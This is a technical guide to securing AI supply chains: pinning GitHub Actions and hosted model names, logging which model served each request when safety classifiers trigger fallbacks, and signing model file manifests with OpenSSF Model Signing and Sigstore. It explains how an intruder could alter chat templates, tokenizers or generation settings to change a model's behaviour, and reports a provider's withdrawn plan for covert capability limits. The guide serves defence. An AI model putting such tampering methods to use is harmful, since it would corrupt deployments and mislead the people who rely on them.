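Since August 2025, GitHub has let administrators require a full commit hash for every action. A workflow that breaks the rule fails instead of producing a warning, according to Wiz's *How to Harden GitHub Actions* (2025). Administrators can also block a particular action or version by putting `!` before its name, which is useful during an attack. According to the Eclipse Foundation, the hash rule doesn't cover reusable workflows, which are complete workflows that other workflows can call, so people can still select those by tag.

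Immutable releases became generally available on October 28, 2025. Once a maintainer publishes an immutable release, nobody can move or delete its tag or change its files. This protects people who select actions by tag, but only if the maintainer has turned the feature on. Vaines objects that an attacker who takes over a project could turn it off again. Later releases could then have movable tags, but the tags of existing immutable releases would stay fixed.

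Immutable releases don't suit short version tags such as `v8`, which maintainers traditionally move to each new release in the series. Classmethod reports that the maintainers of `setup-uv`, an action that installs a Python tool, stopped publishing these tags from version 8 onward, so users must write `@v8.1.0` because `@v8` does not work.

### GitHub's dependency lockfile

Neither measure pins the other actions that an action calls. In March 2026, GitHub (2026) announced a lockfile that would cover them and planned to make it generally available in about six months. The first design put the list of commit hashes inside each workflow file. Several people in the discussion asked for a separate file, partly so that they could require particular reviewers for it, and GitHub changed the design. GitHub opened a public preview on October 14 and made the feature generally available two weeks later,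 about a month later than planned.

The company's engineers create the lockfile with the command `gh actions-lock`. In the small workflow shown in *Lock your GitHub Actions* (van Kemenade, 2026), the command replaced the hash after `actions/checkout` with the readable tag `v7.0.1` and moved the hash to a file called `actions.lock`. From then on, GitHub runs the commit in that file even if someone moves the tag. Each entry also contains GitHub's internal ID numbers for the repository and its owner. If the repository is deleted and a stranger creates another under the same name, the new repository's numbers won't match those in the lockfile.

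re_taro_ (2026), in *GitHub Actions の lockfile と workflow 定義がずれたとき何が起こるのか*, tested what happens when the lockfile and the workflow disagree:

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| The workflow requests a version that the lockfile lacks | GitHub refuses to start the run |
| The lockfile contains a commit from an unrelated project | The job fails before its first step |
| The lockfile contains an older commit of the right action | The older code runs |
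| Nobody has added the workflow to the lockfile | GitHub resolves the tag as before |

The older commit is a concern because someone who can edit the lockfile could restore a version with a known flaw. The command's checking mode, `gh actions-lock --verify`, did report the mismatch, so the company should run it on every proposed change. Administrators can use a separate policy, "Require lockfile", to deal with forgotten workflows.

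According to GitHub's documentation, as re_taro_ quotes it, each recorded commit must also be reachable from the history of its tag or branch. That rule should stop the attack in Vaines's essay. The test with the unrelated commit doesn't confirm this, because GitHub couldn't find that commit at all, whereas it can find one from a fork. The rule doesn't protect a team that creates its lockfile while an attacker controls the tag, because the malicious commit is then reachable from that tag.

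*GitHub Actions の lockfile対応* (songmu, 2026) explains that a company that keeps actions in its own repository should begin references to them with `$/` instead of the usual `./`. With `./`, GitHub uses whatever copy an earlier step placed on the machine, and the lockfile may not apply correctly.

The lockfile covers actions and reusable workflows, but not the container images, packages and scripts they fetch, so it would not have pinned the image behind `pyupio/safety`. GitHub also warns that locking a dependency doesn't show whether it is safe, and advises reviewing the code first.

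### How common pinning is

Few projects pin all their actions. The website *Pin GitHub Actions* examined the 10,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars in June 2025. About 40% did not use GitHub Actions, and only 3% of the rest, roughly 180 repositories, pinned every action.

depmedic's *The Pin Bar 2026* (2026) gives a more favorable picture of 20 well-known projects. They contained 1,461 references to actions and pinned 59.4% of them, but only 6 of the 20 projects pinned everything. Since a single loose reference is enough to disqualify a project, the share of fully pinned projects is always likely to be much lower than the share of pinned references. The sample is also small, and depmedic, which makes a tool that checks for pins, chose the projects.

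The initial work is manageable for a software company. Semgrep's *Speedrunrunning SHA pinning for GitHub Actions org-wide* (2026) describes how one engineer made about 80 sets of changes in a couple of days and then turned on enforcement for about 350 repositories. Somebody has to keep the pins up to date afterwards. According to GitHub, its Dependabot service does not send security alerts for actions that a workflow selects by hash, so the company needs another way to learn of flaws in the versions it has pinned.

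Lockfiles will make the adoption of pinning harder to measure. Because `gh actions-lock` puts tags back into the workflow files, a survey that searches those files for 40-character hashes will count a fully locked project as unpinned. Older checking tools also misclassify these projects. Van Kemenade notes that zizmor recognizes lockfiles only from version 1.32.0, and that earlier versions recommend restoring the hashes.

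## Pin and log models reached through an API

The platform team can't pin `general-model` the way the cluster's operators pinned `reader-8b`, because Anthropic doesn't provide any files to hash. A fixed name for a hosted model is a promise by the provider. The team can still choose the name with the strongest promise, find out what that promise doesn't cover, and log which model each request reached.

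### Fixed names

Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind a model ID and releases every update under a new ID. The promise doesn't cover aliases such as `claude-sonnet-4-5`, so the platform team should replace that name in the gateway's configuration with `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. Names from the 4.6 generation onward, such as `claude-sonnet-4-6` and `claude-opus-5`, already refer to snapshots and don't need to be replaced.

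One snapshot can have several fixed names. Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, uses `anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0` for the same model, and Google Cloud puts the date after an `@`. A team that buys from more than one service needs a list of equivalent names, or one model will look like several in its logs.

OpenAI also gives some of its models dated names. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI moved the undated name `gpt-realtime-mini` to a newer snapshot on January 13, 2026, and pointed customers who needed the old one to `gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06`. OpenAI shut down the older snapshot about six months later, on July 23, according to its *Deprecations*.

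Google sorts its Gemini model names into four kinds. A stable name, such as `gemini-3.5-flash`, selects a specific model. Preview names select models that Google may withdraw with two weeks' notice. Names that end in `latest` move to a new model with each release. Google doesn't promise that the model behind an experimental name will stay the same or stay available. It recommends stable names for most production use, but its promise that stable models "usually don't change" is weaker than Anthropic's.

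### Names that providers move

OpenAI's `chat-latest` selects a model that ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI introduced the name on May 5, 2026 and moved it to a new version on May 28, June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, so customers got a new model every three to nine weeks. Until June, OpenAI described it as the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, and since August as the latest model available to ChatGPT's paying users. The changelog doesn't name the individual versions, so a customer who preferred the version in use in September can't find a name there to request. OpenAI recommends other models for production.

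A version number in a name doesn't guarantee that the name will always point to the same model. OpenAI released `gpt-5.3-chat-latest` on March 3, 2026 and pointed it at a newer model 13 days later. The name `gpt-5.6` is also an alias. OpenAI sells three GPT-5.6 models, called Sol, Terra and Luna, and routes `gpt-5.6` to `gpt-5.6-sol`, the most capable of them.

Google emails customers two weeks before it moves a `latest` name. In 2026, it moved `gemini-flash-latest` to `gemini-3-flash-preview` on January 21 and to `gemini-3.5-flash` on May 19. Customers who used this name during the four months in between were using a preview model, even if they would not have chosen one.

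### Changes under a fixed name

A provider can also change a model's behavior without moving its name to another version. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026. Three days later, it fixed an image-encoding bug that had made both models worse at understanding pictures, but kept their names the same. It advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations and retry any work the bug had affected.

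OpenAI had made a similar fix to GPT-5.4 in March and told customers they didn't need to do anything. When it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster in February, it said that the model and its weights were unchanged. It didn't say this about either image fix, so customers can't tell from the changelog whether those fixes changed any weights.

Anthropic's promise allows changes of this kind because it doesn't cover the software around the weights, which includes safety classifiers, automated checks that can decline a request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company updated one of the classifiers for Claude Fable, its most capable public model line, on August 6, 2026. The update applied first to Anthropic's own apps and API, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms to follow later. In the meantime, the same request to the same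 snapshot could be answered on one platform and declined on another.

### Retirement and redirects

A pin to a hosted model eventually expires. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. For example, it announced on June 11, 2026 that `gpt-5-2025-08-07` would shut down on December 11. The minimum is three months for specialized versions, such as its coding models, and notice for previews may be as short as two weeks. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. OpenAI sends the notices by email, so a company using its models should make sure they reach the platform team as well as the billing contact.

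Google Cloud says it announces a stable model's retirement date once the next stable version is out, and blocks new access to the model one month before that date.

Providers also differ in what they do with requests that arrive after the retirement date. A request to Google Cloud for a retired model typically returned a "not found" error in the spring of 2026, and OpenAI makes retired models inaccessible. An error interrupts the service, but it tells the customer that the model has gone. Google's other route to the same models, the Gemini API, used to work this way as well. In December 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* still defined a shutdown as the point when the model's endpoint is "no longer available". During 2026, Google began to send requests for some retired models to newer ones:

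| Name requested | Model that answers | Since |
|---|---|---|
| `gemini-3-pro-preview` | `gemini-3.1-pro-preview` | March 9, 2026 |
| `gemini-3.5-flash` | `gemini-3.6-flash` | October 8, 2026 |
| `gemini-3.7-flash` | `gemini-3.8-flash` | October 8, 2026 |
| `gemini-2.5-pro` | `gemini-3.8-flash` | December 1, 2026 |
| `gemini-2.5-flash` | `gemini-3.5-flash-lite` | December 1, 2026 |
| `gemini-4-argon` | `gemini-4-carbon` | December 15, 2026 (planned) |

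The December rows come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements. All but the first of these names belonged to generally available models, the kind Google recommends for production.

Google redirected the name Gemini 3.7 Flash only eight weeks after releasing the model. Its release notes first mention the redirect on the day it took effect, although customers may have received an email earlier. Customers who use `gemini-flash-latest` are entitled to two weeks' notice, so in this case the movable name came with a clearer commitment than the stable one. Google also wrote on September 18 that the Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated, then deprecated two of them on November 2.

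The replacement can come from a different model line. Google now sends requests for `gemini-2.5-pro` to a model from its Flash line, which it designs for speed and low cost, and bills them at that model's rates. Releasebot also lists breaking changes, including sampling settings that the newer model no longer accepts. Gemini 4 Carbon accepts the same requests as Gemini 4 Argon and costs the same per token, but it may write more reasoning before it answers. Google therefore advises customers to review their output limits and timeouts before December 15.

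Companies between the customer and the provider make the same choice. Retell AI (2026), which runs a platform for voice agents, was due to move its customers from `claude-4.0-sonnet` to `claude-4.6-sonnet`, and from three older Gemini models to newer ones, on May 25, 2026. A customer of Vercel, a web-hosting company with a model gateway, discovered a redirect from benchmark results that looked wrong. James asked in *does vercel actually have gemini-3-pro access, or is it counterfeit?* whether Vercel had secretly sent requests for Gemini 3 Pro to its successor. Vercel's staff confirmed that it had. Many customers relied on the retired model, and Vercel wanted to prevent an outage in their applications. The customer paid the same price for the successor as for the model requested.

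### Names that tools add

Tools can add aliases of their own. What Claude Code's short names, such as `opus` and `sonnet`, select depends on where the customer buys access. Anthropic's *Model configuration* lists the following:

| Alias | Anthropic's API | Claude Platform on AWS | Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `opus` | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.6 |
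| `sonnet` | Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
| `haiku` | Haiku 5.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |

Two engineers who both type `sonnet` may therefore be using models several releases apart. The gateway can also change which model an alias selects. The alias `fable` normally selects Fable 5.1, but it selects Fable 5 in sessions that use the Claude apps gateway.

The model also depends on the installed version of Claude Code. On Anthropic's API, `sonnet` selects Sonnet 5.5 in version 2.1.284 and later, and Sonnet 5 in the releases just before that. Updating Claude Code can therefore change the model even if the engineer's settings and the names on Anthropic's servers stay the same.

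To prevent this, the company can set variables such as `ANTHROPIC_DEFAULT_SONNET_MODEL` to a full model name, which fixes what the alias selects. A full name in an engineer's personal settings is less reliable, because from version 2.1.257 Claude Code replaces `claude-fable-5` there with the alias `fable` if the engineer connects directly to Anthropic. It shows "(auto-updated)" once when it does this. Claude Code doesn't change names in project or administrator settings.

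Administrators can restrict which models people may choose in Claude Code, but the entry `claude-opus-5` also permits Opus 5.5 because Claude Code matches the beginning of the name. Since version 2.1.283, administrators can set `availableModelsMatch` to `"exact"` so that each full name on the list permits only the version it specifies.

Claude Code normally warns users when it replaces a requested model with a newer version, but it omits the warning when a script requests JSON output. Those scripts have to read the `modelUsage` field of the result to find out which model Claude Code used.

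### Rerouting for safety

Providers sometimes redirect individual requests to another model for safety reasons. In February 2026, OpenAI began sending some requests for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2, which was less capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety policy. The skills that help people find and repair weaknesses can also help attackers. OpenAI expected the redirection to affect a very small share of traffic.

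Customers could check their API request logs to see which model had responded. At first, only a test version of OpenAI's command-line tool displayed a notice, but OpenAI planned to add notices to its other programs within days. Some early checks applied to whole accounts. Affected customers could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining a program for verified users.

Anthropic reroutes requests for a similar reason. It at first kept models of this class from the public because they were so good at finding software vulnerabilities, and it also wants to stop people from using Fable models to make biological weapons. Rerouting lets it offer a Fable model to the public while a less capable Opus model answers some requests. Anthropic admits that the checks are deliberately broad and also stop harmless requests, but users who would otherwise have been refused can at least get an answer from Opus.

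When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, most of these restrictions were visible to users, but Anthropic also planned to limit the model's effectiveness on one category of requests without telling them. It disclosed this in the model's 319-page safety document, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), and estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers objected within hours, and some called it "secret sabotage".

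Anthropic reversed the decision the next day and apologized. Its spokesperson said that flagged requests would "visibly fall back to Opus 4.8" and that API customers would receive a reason for each refusal (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). The software developer Simon Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

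The two news reports describe the original measure differently. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Fable switched to a less capable model, while Goldman writes that Fable itself gave a weakened answer. Goldman's account is probably more accurate because it quotes the safety document, which refers to "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness". The difference matters for logging because an accurate `model` field would show a switch to another model, but not a deliberately weakened answer from the requested model.

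### The effect on evaluations and audits

WinBuzzer reports that researchers worried mainly that hidden limits could distort evaluations, since a weakened answer looks like an ordinary model failure. It also argues that the small share of affected traffic is misleading, because those requests come mostly from people who test or build advanced models. Similarly, an auditor who investigates a bad answer months later needs to know which model produced it.

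Visible refusals and fallbacks can also distort an evaluation if nobody records them. Suppose Fable would solve 80% of the tasks in a test and Opus 60%, and the classifiers decline one task in ten, regardless of difficulty. If declined tasks count as failures, Fable's measured score drops to 72%. If Opus answers them instead, the measured score is 78%, but it describes a mixture of the two models.

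Inspect, an open-source evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), records the requested model and the serving model separately. AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that an unnoticed refusal typically scores zero and is then "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". Users can make Inspect report refusals as errors instead. Inspect also counts the fallbacks in each task, so evaluators can exclude tasks with fallbacks or report them separately.

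A visible notice tells people who want to get around a safeguard when it has intervened, a risk that WinBuzzer reports Anthropic had warned about. Anthropic also expected more harmless requests to be caught while it adjusted the classifiers. But if safeguards intervened secretly, users would have reason to suspect them in every unexplained failure, including the many that have nothing to do with safeguards. Anthropic accepted that it had made the wrong trade-off.

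### What an API caller is told

In Anthropic's apps, fallback is on by default. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. On the API, customers have to request fallback. If they haven't, a declined request returns the status code for success, with a `stop_reason` of `refusal` and often no text. A program that checks only the status code will treat this as an empty answer.

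Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes the `fallbacks` setting, which lets customers turn on fallback to another model. With the value `"default"`, Anthropic chooses that model. This value is another movable reference, because Anthropic's recommendations can change and its model lookup call doesn't show them. Customers can instead list up to three models, which the API tries in order. The list applies only when a safety classifier declines a request. If the requested model is overloaded, the API returns an error.

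After a switch, the response's `model` field contains the name of the model that wrote the returned answer. A block of type `fallback` marks the point where one model took over from another, and the `usage.iterations` list has an entry for each attempt.

A simple logging program can still record the wrong model when the API streams an answer piece by piece. The opening message includes the requested model's name, but if a classifier stops that model partway through, the fallback model writes the rest. The program has to read the `fallback` block or the final usage data to detect the switch.

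The second concerns long conversations. After a fallback, Anthropic remembers for about an hour which model took over and usually sends later requests in the same conversation directly to that model. These responses have no `fallback` block because no model declined the request, so a program that checks only for the block would attribute the answers to Fable. The `model` field and `usage.iterations` are correct here too.

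### A worked log entry

Suppose the platform team has since pointed `general-model` at `claude-fable-5` and listed `claude-opus-4-8` as the only fallback. An employee asks a question, a classifier declines it, and Opus answers. The assistant's log entry could look like this:

| Field | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time | `2026-12-04T14:32:07Z` | The assistant's clock |
| Requested model | `general-model` | The assistant's request |
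| Gateway | LiteLLM, image `sha256:…` | The gateway's deployment settings |
| Name sent to the provider | `claude-fable-5` | The gateway's own log |
| Resolved model | `claude-fable-5`, looked up at 14:00 | Anthropic's lookup call |
| Model reported as serving | `claude-opus-4-8` | `model` and `usage.iterations` in the response |
| Reason for the difference | Fallback after a refusal | The `fallback` block |
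| Response ID | `msg_…` | The response |

Many programs keep a single field called "model". In this example, it might contain `general-model`, `claude-fable-5` or `claude-opus-4-8`, depending on which part of the software wrote it, and a reader of the log couldn't tell which part that was.

The name the gateway sent should come from the gateway's log, not its configuration file, because the file doesn't show entries that an administrator has added to the database.

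Here the resolved model is the same as the name sent, because `claude-fable-5` is a fixed snapshot. With the old alias, the gateway would have sent `claude-sonnet-4-5` and the lookup would have returned `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. The team can look the name up once an hour instead of for every request and store the time of the lookup, although an alias might move between lookups. If a provider has no lookup call, the team can take the value from the provider's changelog.

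If the resolved and serving models differ and no reason is logged, someone should investigate. The cause may be a provider redirect or a gateway rule. The team should also check that the gateway passes on the provider's `model` field unchanged, since software can put its own label there, as vLLM does. Even an unchanged field contains only what the provider reports. To verify that report, the company would need to test the answers or obtain remote attestation, a hardware-signed report about the software on a remote machine.

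The logged time lets the team match each answer to changes that don't alter the model's name. If the company had used GPT-6 Sol to read scanned invoices in September, the log entries from before and after the image fix would contain the same model names. The team would have to use the date to choose which scans to process again, and include all those from September 25, because OpenAI's changelog doesn't give the hour of the fix.

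## Build, sign and verify a manifest of the model's files

A pinned commit fixes which version of `reader-8b` the company runs, but it doesn't show that the lab approved that version. A manifest signed by the lab shows that approval, and the company can also use it to check copies that have no Git history.

The main open format for such manifests is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) developed it with Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, and offers a free program, `model_signing`, that creates and checks the signatures. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, recommends OMS over several older formats that it describes as too slow for large models, too complex or too closely tied to one company's tools.

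### From a folder to a signature

Suppose the lab's folder contains four files. The words in capitals stand for their SHA-256 digests:

| Path | What the file holds | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| `chat_template.jinja` | The pattern that turns a conversation into the text the model reads | `DIGEST-TEMPLATE` |
| `config.json` | The model's architecture and settings | `DIGEST-CONFIG` |
| `model.safetensors` | The weights | `DIGEST-WEIGHTS` |
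| `tokenizer.json` | The rules for splitting text into units | `DIGEST-TOKENIZER` |

The lab runs `model_signing sign` on the folder, and the program does the following:

1. It lists the files. It leaves out Git's own files and the signature file, which cannot contain its own digest.
2. It hashes each file. It can also split a large file into pieces, called shards, and hash each one separately.
3. It puts the entries in a fixed order. Two computers may list the same folder differently, and without this step they would produce different manifests from identical files.
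4. It places the entries in an in-toto statement. In-toto is a standard format for claims about software. Each statement has a subject, which identifies what the claim is about, and a predicate, which contains the claim.
5. It signs the statement and puts both the statement and the signature in a DSSE envelope (the letters stand for "Dead Simple Signing Envelope").
6. It stores the envelope in a Sigstore bundle, together with the material that a verifier needs, such as a certificate. The bundle is a single file, usually `model.sig`.

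The finished file has three layers:

```
Sigstore bundle (model.sig)
├── verification material (key, certificate or log entry)
└── DSSE envelope
    ├── signature
    └── in-toto statement
        └── paths and digests of the four files
```

The signature in the envelope covers the statement and a label for its type. If *b* is the statement, *t* the label and *k* the private key, the signature is

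*s* = Sign*ₖ*("DSSEv1", length of *t*, *t*, length of *b*, *b*).

The label stops an attacker from presenting a signed statement as some other kind of document, and the lengths fix where each part ends.

Descriptions of the format differ on where the list of files goes. *Model Transparency*, the guide to Red Hat's edition of the program, puts the paths and digests in the subject. *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, ralphbean's proposal to the project's developers, describes the subject as a single root hash for the whole model. The signature protects the full list in both layouts. A root hash lets other documents, such as a build record, refer to the model by one value.

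OMS signatures are detached, meaning they are stored in their own file and leave the model's files unchanged. CoSAI considered storing signatures inside the model files, but that would have required the maintainers of every model format to add support for them.

### Verification in order

The company's operators verify a model with a command like this one, which applies to a signer who logged in through an identity provider:

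```
model_signing verify reader-8b \
  --signature model.sig \
  --identity "<the lab's signing identity>" \
  --identity_provider "<the login service>"
```

A complete verification has five checks:

1. **Signature.** Does the signature match the statement? Until the program knows this, anyone could have written the list of files.
2. **Signer identity.** Is the signer the one the company accepts for this model?
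3. **File digests.** Does each listed file on the disk have the signed digest?
4. **Missing files.** Is every listed file there?
5. **Extra files.** Does the folder contain anything that isn't on the list?

Sigstore's *model_signing*, the program's documentation, describes the last three as one comparison. The program builds a new manifest from the folder, and verification succeeds only if it equals the signed one. The table shows which checks fail after different changes to the example folder:

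| Change | Signature | Identity | Digests | Missing | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Someone edits `chat_template.jinja` | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |
| Someone adds `generation_config.json` | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | **Fail** |
| Someone deletes `config.json` | Pass | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| Someone edits the template and its digest in the manifest | **Fail** | – | – | – | – |
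| Someone edits the template and signs a new manifest with their own key | Pass | **Fail** | – | – | – |

After the edit to the template, the digest of `chat_template.jinja` no longer equals `DIGEST-TEMPLATE`. The signature remains valid because the signed list hasn't changed.

The added file matters because vLLM reads default sampling settings from `generation_config.json` if a model has one. An intruder could use it to make the model choose its words more randomly, which would make its answers about contracts less reliable. The digests of all four original files would still match, so a check of only the listed files would miss the change.

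The program's error message may not show which check failed. In Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), an engineer signs one of IBM's Granite models, deletes `config.json` and verifies the model again. The program reports "Signature mismatch", although the signature is intact. An operator who sees this message should compare the manifest's list of files with the model's current files before suspecting a forged signature.

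Operators can also weaken the check by accident. The program lets them exclude paths, and the Sigstore documentation gives an example that leaves out `README.md`. An excluded file can have any content without causing a failure, so the company should never exclude a file that the server reads. CoSAI also permits users to verify only the files they need, such as when a repository offers the same weights in two formats. That is safe if the server can't reach the other files, which operators can ensure by copying the verified files to a separate folder.

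The program rejects symbolic links by default, and Hugging Face's local cache consists of such links to files stored elsewhere. The operators can use `--allow_symlinks` or download the model to an ordinary folder.

### Why one long hash is a poor substitute

A simpler method would be to join all the files end to end, hash the result and sign that one digest. The joined bytes, however, don't record where each file begins. If one file contains `AB` and the next contains `C`, the digest is the same as for files containing `A` and `BC`:

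SHA-256(`AB` followed by `C`) = SHA-256(`A` followed by `BC`).

The digest also leaves out the files' names. Someone could rename `tokenizer.json` to `unused.json` without changing the digest, because the file would still come last in alphabetical order. The server would then fail to find its tokenizer, or would use another one.

The lab could fix this by adding each file's name and length before its content. But the operators still couldn't tell from a failed check which file had changed, or verify one file without reading all the others. The program also couldn't hash the files in parallel, because SHA-256 uses the result from each block of data to process the next.

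A program can read and hash a file in small pieces, so Red Hat's further objection, that checking a single signature requires loading the entire model into memory, is mistaken.

Signing each file separately doesn't show that the files belong together. If the lab publishes two signed versions of `reader-8b`, an intruder could combine the new weights with the old tokenizer, and every signature would be valid even though the lab never released that combination. One signature over the manifest covers the files as a set.

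### Why the small files need protection

The weights make up nearly all of a model's size, but the small files also determine what it does. A changed chat template can add an instruction to every conversation. A changed tokenizer can give the model different text from what the user wrote, and a changed `config.json` can point to an intruder's code.

Some proposals sign less than this. Sharif's Internet-Draft (a proposal for an internet standard) defines a "Model Weight Signature" over the hash of the weights alone. This signature may be useful as one record among several, but it would remain valid if someone replaced the chat template. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) found that signing only the weights leaves templates and similar files unprotected.

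The lab's manifest also can't cover files the company adds. The consultancy's contracts adapter, for example, needs its own signature. The company can put the lab's files, the adapter and its own template in one folder and sign a second manifest for all of them. The lab's signature then shows where the base model came from, and the company's shows which combination it approved.

Publishers sometimes add documents after signing. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, by ralphbean, mentions build records and inventories of a model's components. If the lab puts such a document in the model's folder, the check for extra files will fail. The lab should keep these documents outside the signed set, each with its own signature.

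A signature protects the files only after they are signed. Google (2025) therefore recommends signing during training and verifying before every use, including when someone uploads the model to a hub. CoSAI points out that an insider could change a model between the end of training and publication, so it suggests signing the model at both points. A later investigation can then narrow down when a change happened.

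### Keys, certificates and keyless signing

OMS uses the same manifest whichever way the lab signs it. The choice determines whom the company has to trust:

| | Bare key | Certificate | Keyless signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company trusts | That it has the lab's real public key | A certificate authority | A login provider, Sigstore's certificate authority and its log |
| What becomes public | The public key and the signature | The same, plus the name in the certificate | The signer's identity and the time of signing, permanently |
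| What works offline | Signing and verification | Signing and verification, but not a fresh check for canceled certificates | Verification, with saved copies of Sigstore's public keys |
| How it fails | A thief signs with the private key | A thief signs with the private key, or the authority certifies an impostor | Someone takes over the signer's account, or a provider confirms a false identity |

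Verification with a bare key needs no outside service, which suits a cluster without internet access. The company must obtain the lab's public key through a channel it trusts and keep its own copy, because an intruder who replaces the bundle can also replace any key inside it.

In *Re*, a post on a security mailing list, Josefsson (2026) argues that distributing public keys gets too little attention. PGP, an older system for signing files and email, has always struggled with it. Josefsson thinks this may be because PGP's users at least tried, while newer signing systems have given up on it.

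A stolen private key works until everyone stops accepting it. The lab can reduce the risk of theft by keeping the key in a hardware device, which the program supports through a standard called PKCS #11. The device makes the signatures, so the key never has to be copied to an ordinary computer.

A certificate authority signs a certificate that links a public key to a name. With the authority's root certificate, the company can accept new keys from the lab without installing each one. But the published OMS command for this method takes a root certificate and no signer name, so if the company supplied the root of a large public authority, it might accept a signature from another of that authority's customers. The company should use a root that certifies only the lab's signing keys, or check the signer's name separately.

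Keyless signing does use a key, but only for a few minutes. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends it as the default for models. The process works as follows:

1. The signing program creates a temporary key pair.
2. The signer logs in with a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, which issues a token confirming the signer's identity.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate for the temporary public key.
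4. The program signs the statement with the temporary private key.
5. Sigstore's public log, Rekor, records the signature and certificate and returns proof that it has done so.

The bundle contains the certificate and the proof. A verifier can use the recorded time to confirm that the signature was made while the certificate was valid, so the bundle still works years later.

The company has to specify both the identity and the login provider, because another provider might confirm the same email address for someone else. An automated job can also sign. On GitHub, its identity includes the repository, the workflow file and the branch, so the identity of a job run from the `main` branch ends in `@refs/heads/main`. Anyone who can change that workflow on `main` can therefore sign as the lab without stealing a key.

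The SolarWinds attack is a better example of this last problem than of leaked signing keys, which CoSAI uses it to illustrate. The attackers inserted their code before SolarWinds' own build system signed the product, much as LiteLLM's release system signed version 1.107.0. Short-lived certificates would not have prevented either attack.

### What the transparency log adds

A transparency log is a public record to which its operator can add entries but from which nobody can remove one unnoticed. Rekor arranges its entries in a hash tree. For four entries with hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the root of the tree is

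*R* = H(H(*a*, *b*), H(*c*, *d*)).

To prove that *c* is in the log, Rekor supplies *d* and H(*a*, *b*). The verifier combines them with *c* and checks that the result is *R*, which the log has signed. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log with a billion entries needs about 30 hashes. A similar proof shows that a newer tree contains all of an older one.

The log helps the lab more directly than it helps the company. If someone takes over the lab's account and signs a false model, the company's check will still succeed, but the signature also creates a log entry that the lab can notice. Red Hat advises signers to watch the log for entries under their own identity, and mentions a monitoring tool that Sigstore is developing. If nobody at the lab watches, the entry may help investigators later but won't stop the attack. In OMS, signing with a bare key or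 an ordinary certificate creates no public log entry.

Some people object that Sigstore depends on one central log. Josefsson agrees that it does but doesn't consider this a major problem, because independent monitors and witnesses check the log. Without them, a dishonest operator could show one version of the log to the company and another to the lab. Organizations that don't want to publish their signing activity can run a private Sigstore service, though outsiders then can't monitor it.

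The same system already protects some ordinary software. ONNX, which maintains a format for exchanging models, publishes its Python packages with Sigstore records. Users can check that the project's build system produced a package and that the publisher matches the `onnx/onnx` repository.

### Who signs models

NVIDIA began signing its models in March 2025, shortly before version 1.0 of the signing program came out on April 4. OpenSSF presented the format as a specification on June 25. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company signs every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalog. Signed models have a "Signed" badge there, and customers verify them with NVIDIA's public certificate.

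NVIDIA signs just before publication, so its signature doesn't cover what happened to the files earlier. The catalog also includes models from other developers, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature on that model shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA published, but not that they match the files Meta produced.

Customers following the instructions download the certificate from the same NVIDIA service that supplies the models, so an intruder there could replace both. The company should therefore save the certificate, confirm with NVIDIA through another channel that it is genuine, and use the saved copy from then on.

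NVIDIA's own serving software, NIM, doesn't verify signatures automatically either. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, NIM containers compare checksums when they download a model, but customers have to check the signature themselves. The documented procedure downloads and verifies a separate copy of the model. To show that the running container has the same files, operators would have to compare them with the verified copy.

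Kaggle is at an earlier stage. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that neither Kaggle nor Hugging Face gave any indication that an uploaded model matched what its developer had trained. Later that year, HiddenLayer reported that Google, which owns Kaggle, was prototyping signing, but this doesn't mean that a given Kaggle model has a signature.

IBM offers signatures for its Granite family of open-weight models. IBM's *Signature verification* still calls the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes. IBM uses keyless signing with its own login provider, and users have to specify the identity `Granite.Preview@ibm.com`. They also have to download the actual weights first, because the digests won't match if the folder contains only Git's small pointer files.

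On Hugging Face, the signature is a file stored beside the model, and users run the check themselves. There is little public evidence of OMS signatures from the other large open-weight developers. The company should look for a `model.sig` file in each repository it uses, but it often won't find one. If not, it can review a pinned version of the model and sign its own manifest. That protects the copies inside the company from later changes, but it can't show that the original files came from the lab.

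### The cost of hashing large models

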